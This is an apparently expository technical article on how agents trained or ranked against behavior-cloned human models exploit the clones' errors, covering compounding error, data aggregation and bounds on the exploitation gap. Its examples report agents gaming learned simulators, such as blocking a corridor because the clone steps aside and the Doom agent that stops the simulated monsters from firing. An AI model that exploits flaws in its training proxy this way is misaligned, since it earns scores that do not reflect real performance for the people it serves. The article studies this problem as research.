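# How trained agents exploit the errors of behavior-cloned human models

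## Training and choosing agents with a cloned human

Research on human-AI coordination builds agents that work alongside people, such as a second cook in a kitchen game or an assistant in a conversation. These agents need a partner to practice with, but practicing with people is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often record a limited amount of human play, fit a model that imitates it, and let the agent practice with the model. The simplest way to build this model is behavior cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy that predicts a person's next action from recorded situations. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A clone is a behavior-cloned human model that takes a person's place.

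An agent trained with a cloned human comes to depend on whatever the clone does, including behavior that no real person would show. The points it earns from the clone's mistakes disappear once a person replaces the clone.

### The two games

Most of the evidence comes from two cooperative games. One is Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and a single score. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. A game lasts 400 steps, and at each step a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with what is in front of them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built this simplified version of the commercial video game, with five layouts. In Cramped Room, the cooks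 mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook's side of the kitchen suits a different job. Coordination Ring is a loop that both cooks must travel without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do better if they pass onions over the counter instead of carrying them around it, which is easy to miss. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners.

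Hanabi is a card game for two to five players in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The deck has five colors of ten cards each (three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5). The team tries to play each color in order from 1 to 5, scoring one point per card, up to 25. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all the cards of one color or number in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card or finishing a color returns a token. A wrong play loses the team one of its three lives. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which a team that loses all three scores zero. Hints are too scarce to describe every card in full, so good teams rely on conventions about what a hint implies beyond its literal content.

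### Why people cannot do the training

Reinforcement learning improves an agent by trial and error, making the actions that led to a high score more likely, and it takes a great many games. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) trained its Overcooked agents for 100 to 150 million steps. At 400 steps per game, 150 million steps is 375,000 games. Games in the user study lasted 60 seconds, and at that pace a single agent would need a human partner for 6,250 hours, or about 260 days without a break. Training one agent in simulation took about a day. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) calls training with a person fully in the loop unfeasible.

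By comparison, Carroll and colleagues collected 12 to 17 usable human games per layout, or some 18,000 steps, which is about 45 minutes of play at the same pace. Hanabi researchers have more data because online platforms keep logs of games people played for fun, and Hu and colleagues could use roughly 240,000 of them. But a log contains only the responses people gave in past games. An agent that tries something new needs a partner that can respond to it, and a clone can do so as often as the computer can run it.

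In self-play, an agent learns without human data by playing with copies of itself. This has worked well in competitive games such as chess and Go, but cooperation is harder. In two small games described by Carroll and colleagues, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent blunders, while an agent that plans for a perfect teammate expects 8 and gets only 1 when the teammate blunders. Self-play also tends to produce private conventions. Agents that had trained together at Hanabi used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable, which no human partner would immediately understand. Some exposure to human play therefore seems necessary, and even a crude clone provides a little. In the 2019 Overcooked study, agents trained with a clone outscored self-play agents when playing with real people.

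### From recordings to a trained agent

The standard procedure follows that study, in which Carroll and colleagues paired up people from the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk and logged the state of the kitchen and both players' actions at every step. They split each log into two single-player records and set aside half of the games for a separate human model. The result is a long list of pairs, each consisting of a state s and the action b that a person took in it.

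Fitting the clone is then an ordinary classification problem. A small neural network reads 64 hand-designed features of the kitchen, such as the relative position of the closest onion, and outputs a probability for each of the six actions. Training adjusts the network to minimize the cross-entropy loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log Ĥ(b | s),

where the sum runs over the N recorded steps and Ĥ(b | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action the person really took. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Note that only recorded situations enter the loss, so nothing in it directly constrains the clone anywhere else.

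For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used a network with memory, because the meaning of a hint depends on what happened earlier in the game. The network's top prediction matched the human move 63.63% of the time in games outside the training data. A Hanabi position often allows several sensible moves, so even a good model of human play would not always match the move a person chose.

The next step is to freeze the clone, i.e. to stop updating it, and to treat it as part of the environment. Suppose that the rules of the game give T(s′ | s, a, b), the probability that state s′ follows when the agent does a and its partner does b. With the clone in the partner's seat, the agent faces

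T̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b Ĥ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

The sum averages over the clone's possible actions, so the partner no longer appears in the notation. As Yang and colleagues explain, this turns the two-player problem into a single-agent one, and standard reinforcement learning applies. Carroll and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that shifts the policy toward better-scoring actions while limiting the size of each change. But the algorithm cannot distinguish a quirk of the clone from a rule of the kitchen, because both only help determine what happens next.

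On most layouts, agents that trained with the clone from the first step never learned to cook properly and let a competent clone collect the points by itself. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play on four of the five layouts and phased in the clone, which became the only partner after 3 to 7 million steps.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied the same approach beyond the two games, training an assistant that helps a player build a house in Minecraft when only the player knows the design. They trained it with a fixed human model based on imitation learning. The best of their human models also used search. In a user study, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed.

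In conversation, the human model is a user simulator, a language model that writes the human's turns. Developers either prompt an existing chat assistant to play the user or fine-tune a model on messages that real users wrote. Only the fine-tuned model is strictly a clone, because it is fitted to human behavior by supervised learning. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants make worse simulators. They also found that GPT-4o's performance as the assistant in simulated coding and math conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when a model trained for the user's role replaced a prompted one. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants by reinforcement learning against both kinds of simulator, with the simulated user again determining what the assistant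 saw next.

### Best response and the exploitation gap

Some notation makes the problem precise. Write V(π, H) for the expected return of agent π with person H, that is, the total score the pair earns on average. H can also stand for a person drawn at random from some population, and this is what a user study estimates. V(π, Ĥ) is the same agent's expected return with the clone Ĥ. The best response to the clone is the policy that does best with it:

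BR(Ĥ) = argmax_π V(π, Ĥ).

In any game of interest, reinforcement learning finds the best response only approximately. If the clone were perfect, its best response would also be the best possible partner for the person. With an imperfect clone the two returns come apart, and the difference

V(π, Ĥ) − V(π, H)

is the exploitation gap, provided that the agent's choices depend on the clone's errors.

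The proviso is needed because a clone can also be a generally better player than the person, in which case every agent scores higher with it, whether or not the agent trained on it. By definition, the best response to the clone, π̂, does at least as well with the clone as the best response to the real person, π*, and π* does at least as well with the person as π̂. The difference between an agent's return with the clone and its return with the person is therefore at least as large for π̂ as for π*. The excess is what π̂ gains over π* with the clone plus what it loses to π* with the person. Any difference for π* reflects how easy or hard a partner the clone is compared with the person, not exploitation, since nobody optimized π* against the clone. Nobody knows π* in a real game, so researchers use an agent that did not train on the clone instead.

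In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained a best response to a clone of human players. It averaged 23.19 points with the clone and 16.73 with 56 human testers of mixed ability. This difference of about six and a half points is hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues suspect that the agent overfitted to an imperfect human model, but some of the difference may arise because the clone plays better than people do. The clone averaged 19.72 when playing with itself, whereas the people in its training data averaged 15.88. In evaluation the clone always takes its most probable action, which is rarely a blunder that people make only now and then, so it avoids many of the careless mistakes in the data. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the clone's skill. An agent can also be a good teammate despite a large difference. The same testers scored lower with expert human partners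 than with the agent, averaging only 14.54.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed agent, GPT-5.2, on 165 airline and retail customer service tasks, first with 451 people as customers and then with 31 user simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with prompted simulators. Zhou and colleagues did not train the agent on any of these simulators, so optimization in their experiment cannot explain the 14-point gap. The simulators were easier customers because they gave all their details up front and stayed cooperative when the agent made mistakes.

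An agent can also do worse with a simulated human than with real people. This happened with four simulators that developers had fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behavior, and Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the simulators' trouble in following complicated role-playing instructions. Similarly, the Overcooked clones of Carroll and colleagues fell well short of average human play in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. A clumsy clone lowers V(π, Ĥ), so an agent could exploit the clone heavily and still show no difference in returns between the clone and people.

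### Ranking finished agents

Researchers also use clones to compare finished agents. They pair each candidate with the clone and prefer the one with the highest V(π, Ĥ). This is the same maximization that defines the best response, but over a short list instead of all policies, and it has the same bias. Among agents that are equally good with people, the one that benefits most from the clone's errors will score highest. The optimization pressure is much weaker than in training, because choosing one of eight agents can convey at most three bits of information about the clone, whereas training uses rewards from millions of steps. But the choices add up if a laboratory also uses the clone to select checkpoints, settings and random seeds.

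Researchers differ in how they use clones to score agents. Zhang and colleagues tested their agents with a clone on all five original Overcooked layouts and with 73 people on two of them. The same method came first with the clone and with people, which is reassuring for those two layouts. Liang and colleagues used a clone to score only agents that had trained with simulated partners. They relied on games with real people to evaluate agents that had trained against a clone, because they considered the clone's score too easy for those agents to exploit.

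In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) run a public Hanabi leaderboard and restrict access to its human models by keeping them on their own server. They cloned these models from more than 100,000 human games, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from the clone's choices. To prevent overfitting, each team has to register its experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. With unlimited attempts, a team could keep adjusting its agent until the score went up, which would in effect be training against the human models by hand.

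## How a cloned human goes wrong outside its data

A clone's actions help determine what situations it faces next, so one odd move can put it in a situation no recorded player encountered. Situations that are rare or absent in the human data are called off-distribution. The clone has little data to guide it in these situations, so it becomes more likely to make another odd move, which takes it further from the data. This process is called compounding error.

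### How small mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. The argument is short. Take a game of T steps and a person who always does the same thing in the same situation, and call any other action a mistake. In the situations the person visits, the clone makes a mistake with probability ε_t at step t, which averages ε over the game. Each step can cost the clone at most 1 point. Until its first mistake the clone is exactly where the person would be, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that there is no guarantee about its behavior, so assume the worst and charge it for every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Adding this up over the game gives

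extra cost ≤ Σ_t ε_t · T = εT².

If the mistake rate is constant, about half the game remains on average after a mistake, so the sum is closer to εT²/2. An ordinary classifier makes only εT mistakes because its answers do not affect the next question.

Over the 400 steps of an Overcooked game, a clone that is wrong 1% of the time would make 4 mistakes on average if one mistake didn't lead to others. It has about a 2% chance (0.99^400) of finishing the game without a mistake, and on average about 300 of the 400 steps come at or after the first one. The bound gives 1,600 points, which is more than the 400 the clone could lose, so it is uninformative at this error rate. It is more informative for very accurate clones. At ε = 0.0001, it limits the extra loss to 16 points over 400 steps and 64 over 800.

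*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The program errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item, but when it has to build on its own predictions, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 175 mistakes in 400 steps.

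Mistakes are easier to recover from in most games. A wrong step in Overcooked usually wastes only a moment if a competent cook takes over afterwards, whereas a wrong play in Hanabi permanently loses a life. Let u be the most reward that one wrong action can lose when the person acts from then on. Ross and colleagues show that the clone then loses at most uTε more reward than the person would, which grows only linearly with T. But ε must now be the mistake rate in the situations the clone itself reaches, and training on recorded games does not control that rate.

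The word "mistake" also fits people poorly. By this count, Hu and colleagues' Hanabi clone was wrong on more than a third of its turns, but many of those moves were probably sensible.

### Milder growth under log loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning can do much better than the classical bound suggests. The older analysis counts wrong actions step by step. The logarithmic loss, which is the same as the cross-entropy loss used for the Overcooked clones, adds up over a whole game, so minimizing it means choosing the policy under which the recorded games were most likely as wholes. This let Foster and colleagues compare the clone's games with the expert's games directly. For an expert who never randomizes, n recorded games and a set Π of candidate policies, the clone's expected shortfall is at most on the order of

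R · log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest possible total score. The length of the game matters only through R. If every step can earn points, R grows with T and the shortfall grows linearly. If only success at the end counts, it does not grow at all. In tests with a simulated walking robot the shortfall stayed flat as episodes got longer, and in the Atari game BeamRider it even shrank slightly.

This result requires that one policy serve for all time steps, as it does for the Overcooked clones, and that the set Π contain the expert's real policy. For experts who do randomize, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general when every step can earn points, though a clone can escape it if mistakes are easy to recover from.

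Human data are unlikely to meet the condition on Π. The network behind an Overcooked clone takes only the current state of the kitchen as input, while real players remember what their partner did a minute ago. The recordings also mix players with different habits. No choice of weights lets the network reproduce this behavior exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when no candidate matches the expert, the results of log-loss training again get worse as sequences get longer.

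In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who acts at random a fraction η of the time. To match the error-free version of this expert from recordings alone, a learner needs a number of games that grows as (1−η)^−(T+2), where T is the number of steps in a game. Over 400 steps, that is a factor of about 57 for η = 1% and about 900 million for η = 5%. If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert about situations it reaches itself, the number grows only polynomially with T. Because a human model is supposed to reproduce people's slips, the result matters for clones mainly where the noise comes from the recording, for example from a lag between a key press and the log.

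### When the partner plays unlike a person

The theory so far covers a single actor, which reaches situations outside its training data only through its own mistakes. In a two-player game, the partner's actions also affect which situations arise. A clone could copy people perfectly in every situation that comes up between two humans and still fail when paired with an agent that leads the game into different ones.

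Suppose a certain standoff in a corridor takes up one step in 10,000 when people play each other, and the clone always handles it wrongly. This adds 0.0001 to the clone's measured error rate, which is too little to notice. If an agent's habits cause the same standoff in a fifth of all steps, the clone is wrong in a fifth of all steps. The standoff's contribution to the error rate has grown by a factor of 2,000, because it occurs 2,000 times as often in the agent's games as in the recorded ones. Theorists call the largest such ratio a concentrability coefficient. It is infinite if the agent reaches a situation that the data do not contain.

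Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that in some games no amount of recorded play solves this problem. They study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and clone experts who play an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The amount an opponent can gain against the clones shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded games, but it is also multiplied by the coefficient. They construct a game with an infinite coefficient in which every method that relies on recordings alone fails, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the rules. With a single actor, enough data would solve the problem. Cooperative games need a measure other than an opponent's gain, but their recordings leave out situations in the same way.

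*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) gives a simple example. One player alone decides whether the game moves to a familiar state or to one that the experts rarely visit. Choosing the unfamiliar state is irrational against an expert, but it gives the player an advantage against a clone that has seen too few games there to learn how to respond. An agent trained for a high score therefore has an incentive to look for such states.

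These impossibility results rely on states that resemble nothing in the data. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) shows that well-chosen features can let a clone generalize to states it never saw. The Overcooked clones use such features, since "the closest onion is two squares to the left" means much the same in a corner nobody visited. But these features describe only the present, so the clone can't distinguish a partner who has just stopped from one who has blocked the way for half a minute.

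*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, a 2024 paper on human-AI collaboration, offers some reassuring evidence. It trained clones on people's games with different AI teammates and tested them across teammates. Average accuracy stayed between 75.4% and 78.9%, with no significant differences. But common situations dominate such an average, so a clone can score well and still fail in the rare standoff. The teammate also changed what people did. In one layout, 10 of 12 players went to a star when their AI teammate moved in a way that signaled a preference for it, compared with 5 of 13 when the teammate gave no clear signal.

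### Getting stuck and the random-action patch

The most visible failure is getting stuck. The Overcooked clones of Carroll and colleagues sometimes kept repeating an action that changed nothing, such as walking into each other, where a person would usually try something else. This happens partly because the clones have no memory, so while the kitchen stays the same, their input and action probabilities do too. If the most probable action is to move into a blocked square, a clone that always takes its most probable action will keep pushing until the partner moves. A clone that samples its actions and gives that move a 90% probability will push for ten steps on average.

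Clones can freeze in the same way. People play Overcooked much more slowly than a planning algorithm does, so their recordings contain many steps on which they stand still. A person soon moves again, but a clone that gives "stand still" the highest probability can stay stuck because it has no information about how long it has stood there. Hanabi clones cannot freeze because they must act on every turn, but they can lose a game by using up all three lives.

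More data of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues cloned a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to one. The clone sometimes ended up in that position, and Mario often stayed stuck there. Further demonstrations only added more early jumps, and the clone's performance stopped improving.

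Loops can also involve both players. Carroll and colleagues paired a planning agent built for one clone with a second clone fitted to different games, and made both choose their actions deterministically. The pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, earning little or nothing.

Carroll and colleagues made the clones they used in reinforcement learning take a random action after three or more steps in the same position. This gets a stuck clone moving again, and as far as they could tell, it had no other significant effect on the clone's behavior. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) built a human model by hand because a clone is human-like only on its training distribution. Their model plans its tasks explicitly, and it also takes random actions when it has been stuck for some time.

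But the rule does not match human behavior either. Someone waiting for soup to cook may stand still at the pot, while a clone that follows the rule starts acting at random after three steps. An agent in training can learn to rely on these random actions. Suppose that the agent and the clone meet head-on in a corridor, that the clone can clear the way only by stepping back, and that the rule picks evenly among the six actions. The clone then steps back with probability one in six on each step after the third, so an agent that keeps pushing gets through in about nine steps on average and has little reason to learn to step aside. A human partner might give way at once, or might wait for the agent to move. Carroll and colleagues do not report testing whether their agents came to rely on the rule.

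### Data aggregation

The standard remedy for compounding error is to collect data in the situations the clone reaches. Ross and colleagues call their version DAgger, for dataset aggregation. A clone trained on ordinary demonstrations plays, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and these answers are added to the old data. A new clone is then trained on all the data, and the cycle repeats. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. After 15 rounds the clone never fell off the track, whereas training on extra laps driven by the expert had brought no improvement.

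After roughly uT rounds, at least one clone in the sequence is guaranteed to have an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, including those the clones reached themselves. This bound grows linearly, which ordinary cloning could not guarantee.

A human model that trains an agent needs a modified loop, which Carroll and colleagues proposed as future work:

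1. Train an agent with the current clone.
2. Record new people playing with that agent.
3. Retrain the clone on the old and new games together.
4. Train the next agent with the new clone, and repeat.

This supplies data from the situations that the agent creates when playing with a person. It only partly covers the clone's own drift, because a clone playing in the person's place can still make mistakes that lead to situations no person would reach. To cover those, people would have to label situations from the clone's games or take over from the clone mid-game.

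Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide the closest theory. They study an agent trained inside a learned model of its environment. In Overcooked the rules are given, so the clone is the only learned part and all the model's error comes from it. If the model is fitted once, the trained agent π̂ falls short of any rival policy π′ by at most

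½ (c_π̂ + c_π′) · K · e,

plus whatever the training algorithm failed to optimize. Here e is the model's average error on its training data, K is a factor that grows with the effective length of the task, and c_π is the largest ratio between how often policy π visits a situation and takes an action there and how often the data do. The term c_π′ is small if the data cover good play. The term c_π̂ is the troublesome one, because nobody knows what the trained agent will do until it exists, and the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

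In the iterative version, half of each round's data comes from running the current agent and half from a fixed source such as expert demonstrations. The bound then becomes c_π′ · K · e, where e is averaged over the rounds, and no longer depends on c_π̂. On a simulated helicopter, the iterative version beat fitting the model once, whichever source supplied the fixed half. An older method that used demonstrations only in the first round improved at first and then plateaued, which suggests that a human model's training data should keep a substantial share of human-human games.

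The guarantee covers the best agent in the sequence or a random pick from it, but not necessarily the last one. It is also weak if no clone can fit the pooled data well. People, unlike helicopters, can also adapt to an agent's habits, which Carroll and colleagues saw happen within a single game. Recordings made with an early agent may therefore not reflect how people play with a later one.

The case for asking the expert questions during training is much stronger when there is a second player. With a single actor, Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, such questions cannot improve on log-loss cloning. For two players, Freihaut and colleagues give two algorithms that approach an equilibrium even when the concentrability coefficient is infinite. One of them repeatedly computes a best response to the current clone and asks the expert what to do in a situation that comes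 up when the two play each other. Halving the permitted gap to equilibrium multiplies the number of questions by 16, or by 256 if no ready-made best response is available, whereas ordinary cloning with good coverage needs only 4 times as much data.

The estimate of human time depends on whether it is based on the theorems or on practice. With a few games per round, the basic theorem of Ross and colleagues requires on the order of u²T² rounds. For u = 1 and T = 400 steps, that is 160,000 rounds, or about 2,700 hours even with a single one-minute game per round, though they expect that a sharper analysis would require far fewer rounds. Their experiments used 20 rounds. If each round repeated the original Overcooked collection of about 45 minutes per layout, 20 rounds would take 15 hours of play per layout, plus perhaps a day of computing per round to train the next agent, which a laboratory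 could manage once.

Later agents would require new recordings, however. A new algorithm, a different reward or even another random seed can produce an agent that behaves differently, and the earlier recordings help only where it visits the same situations as its predecessors. The guarantee covers only the agents in the sequence.

No published study seems to have run the full loop with human partners. The 2024 paper on beliefs about AI intention pooled people's games with several AI teammates into one human model, but did not repeat the cycle. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recorded people giving instructions to a cloned agent in a simulated playhouse. In some sessions, a second person watched and took control whenever the agent was failing. The team collected judgments on 364,690 episodes,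 including games between two people, or about 30,000 hours at five minutes each. The team used these judgments to improve the agent, not to retrain a model of the person. During training, the agent mostly faced replays of recorded instructions, which could not answer clarifying questions.

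## How optimization finds and uses the errors

The agent's play determines which of the clone's errors affect the score. An error has no effect if the agent never reaches the situation where it occurs, but it can largely determine the score if that situation comes up in every game.

### A bound on the return error

Take a game of T steps that pays between 0 and 1 point per step. In situation s, the total variation distance

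d(s) = ½ Σ_b |Ĥ(b | s) − H(b | s)|

measures how far the clone's action probabilities are from the person's. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if the two never do the same thing. If the person remembers earlier moves, s has to include the history of the game.

Now imagine a series of mixed partners. Partner k is the person for the first k steps and the clone for the rest, so partner 0 is the clone throughout and partner T is the person throughout. Write V_k for the agent's expected return with partner k. The difference between the two returns then splits into T terms:

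V(π, Ĥ) − V(π, H) = Σ_t (V_{t−1} − V_t).

Partners t − 1 and t differ only at step t. Before that step both are the person, so the agent reaches the same situations with the same probabilities. Afterwards both are the clone. At step t itself, one can match up their random choices so that they differ with probability d(s_t), and at most T − t + 1 points are still available. Adding up the terms gives

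|V(π, Ĥ) − V(π, H)| ≤ Σ_t (T − t + 1) · E[d(s_t)] ≤ T² · ε_π,

where ε_π is the clone's average action error over the situations that come up when this agent plays with the person. The human data do not appear in the formula. A low error on recorded games limits the return error only if the agent's games resemble the recorded ones.

The mixed partners can also play in the reverse order, with the clone starting and the person taking over. The average is then taken over situations from the games that training produces, in which the agent plays with the clone. A developer could therefore estimate the relevant error by asking people what they would do in a sample of those situations.

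Like the εT² bound on cloning, this one is usually too loose to give a useful number. It tightens in the same way, to uTε_π, if no single action by the partner can change the rest of the score by more than u points. In general, what a situation adds to the return error depends on how often the agent reaches it, how differently the clone acts from the human there, and how much that difference changes the score.

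Freihaut and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for competitive games. Their bound averages over the states that the best response to the clone visits when it plays against the real expert. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) bounds the same kind of discrepancy for an agent that trains with learned models of several other players and of the game's rules.

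### The blocked corridor

Suppose ordinary play earns 100 points with any partner. If the agent instead blocks a corridor to save itself a detour, it earns 130 points when the partner steps aside and 40 when the partner does not. The clone steps aside 90% of the time, but people do so 30% of the time.

| Agent's policy | Return with the clone | Return with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 100 | 100 |
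| Blocking | 0.9 · 130 + 0.1 · 40 = 121 | 0.3 · 130 + 0.7 · 40 = 67 |

The best response to the clone is to block, which gains the agent 21 points with the clone but loses it 33 with people. The blocking agent's exploitation gap is the sum of these, 54 points. This also equals the action error of 0.6 multiplied by the 90 points that depend on the partner's choice. Ordinary play has no gap with the same clone because it never leads to a blocked corridor.

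People rarely block each other in corridors. If blocked corridors make up 0.2% of the recorded situations, and the clone has an error of 0.6 there and is perfect everywhere else, its average error on the data is 0.002 · 0.6 = 0.0012. A validation test, which checks the clone's predictions on recorded games it did not train on, will not detect an error this small. In a blocked corridor, the clone's top prediction is right 30% of the time instead of the 70% it could reach, which lowers its overall accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. With 9,000 validation steps, about half of what Carroll and colleagues collected, sampling noise alone is about 0.4 points for a clone with an accuracy of about 77%.

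Someone who knew to check the blocked corridors would still see the error easily. The 9,000 steps contain 18 blocked corridors. If these are separate incidents, the clone predicts that people step aside in about 16, but people actually do so in about 5.

An error of the same size can also be harmless. With the clone, blocking earns the agent more reward than playing normally only if the clone steps aside more than two thirds of the time. A clone that stepped aside 60% of the time would be wrong by 30 percentage points, but the agent would play normally and people would lose nothing.

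An error that makes a policy look too good leads the agent to choose it and inflates the agent's score, but the opposite error only hides an opportunity. If people stepped aside 90% of the time and the clone only 30%, blocking would be the better policy with people, but the agent would avoid it and miss out on 21 points. Its score with the clone would still be accurate, because the policy it chose would earn 100 points with either partner.

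### How training gets there

Reinforcement learning can find the clone's errors by trial and error, without a deliberate search. Early in training, the agent acts largely at random and occasionally blocks the corridor. Those games average 121 points and the others average 100, so the algorithm makes blocking a little more likely. If the agent blocks in a fraction p of its games, it averages 100 + 21p points with the clone and 100 − 33p with people. Every increase in p therefore raises the training score while making the agent a worse partner for people. A developer who watches only the training curve sees the score rise steadily from 100 to 121.

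The clone's average error over the agent's games also grows. In the earlier standoff example, it rises from 0.0012 to 0.06 if the trained agent spends a tenth of its steps in blocked corridors.

Ross and Bagnell expected that, in practice, a fitted model could greatly underestimate the cost of an action where data are scarce, and that optimizing in the model would then favor policies that go there. They also show that their bound for a model fitted once is tight, meaning that the loss reaches it in some examples. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that computing a best response to a human model creates an incentive to exploit the model's biases by exploring states unlike those in games between people.

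Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to revisit. They prove that finding the policy for which a simulator is most misleading is equivalent to a standard reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward at each step measures the simulator's error there. An algorithm that is good at earning rewards is therefore also well suited to finding a simulator's mistakes. An ordinary agent does not receive that reward, so it pursues only the errors that raise its own score.

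In robotics, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) measured how far optimization moves away from the data. Singh trained neural networks on 200 seconds of fall-free walking by a four-legged robot to predict its motion, and then trained walking policies inside these learned simulators. At most 0.2% of episodes in the learned simulators ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes in a conventional physics simulator. During simulated training, the policies produced situations and commands that lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a working policy released by the system's original developers.

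Singh also found that a simulator can get better at predicting recorded motion while the policies trained in it get worse. He took a simulator that did produce walking policies, fine-tuned 18 copies of it on new data, and trained policies in each copy. All 18 predicted held-out motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Those 13 included the three copies with the lowest short-range error. The evidence is limited to one robot, one gait and copies of one simulator, with no hardware tests.

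### Passive reliance and active steering

An agent can benefit from a clone's errors without causing them. Suppose the clone fetches a dish every time a soup is ready, while people do so only most of the time. An agent that never fetches dishes loses nothing in training, but when it plays with a person, some soups stay in the pot. This is passive reliance, in which the agent leaves work to a clone that always does it. An extreme example is the Overcooked agents that never learned to cook because they let a competent clone collect the points by itself.

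In active steering, the agent's actions lead the game into states where the clone misbehaves. The corridor agent does this by blocking the corridor, which would otherwise be free.

Passive reliance can develop in ordinary situations that the recordings cover well, so a developer has a fair chance of finding the error in validation and correcting it with more data of the same kind. Active steering leads to situations that rarely arise when people play together, so more recordings of ordinary play add little there.

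In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 games of the video game Doom played at random and trained a neural network to predict how the game continues. The network replaced the whole game rather than a human partner, but the agent's score depended on how the network's monsters behaved. The monsters throw fireballs from across a room, and the agent earns one point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the agent entirely inside the network and then moved it to the real game.

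In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. No movement has this effect in the real game. The agent could also read the network's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find. Agents in Overcooked have a similar advantage because they see the whole kitchen, which is all that a clone without memory uses to choose its actions.

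Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the network's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so an agent could get a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
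| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two agents with the best training scores did slightly worse in the real game than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210. More randomness in the learned game helped because a trick that depends on an exact prediction stops working when the prediction varies. Too much randomness made the learned game so hard that the agent learned less.

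Neither passive reliance nor active steering requires intent. The Doom agent was a linear formula with 1,088 adjustable numbers. The training method generated many variants of these numbers, measured how long each variant survived, and moved toward the better ones. The agent did not need a representation of the real game or of how the model differed from it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the experiment and says that an agent trained in a world model "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network."

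### Selecting among finished agents

When a laboratory uses a clone to rank finished agents, the top agent's score tends to be too high. Suppose 20 agents all earn the same return with people. Each agent's return with the clone differs from that by an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the agent with the highest score appears about 19 points better than it is. With 5 agents the average overestimate is about 12 points, and with 100 it is about 25.

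The error here is the difference between an agent's true average score with the clone and its true average score with people. Playing more games with the same clone reduces sampling noise but leaves this difference unchanged. Scoring the winning agent again with a second human model removes the inflation in its score only to the extent that the two models' errors are independent.

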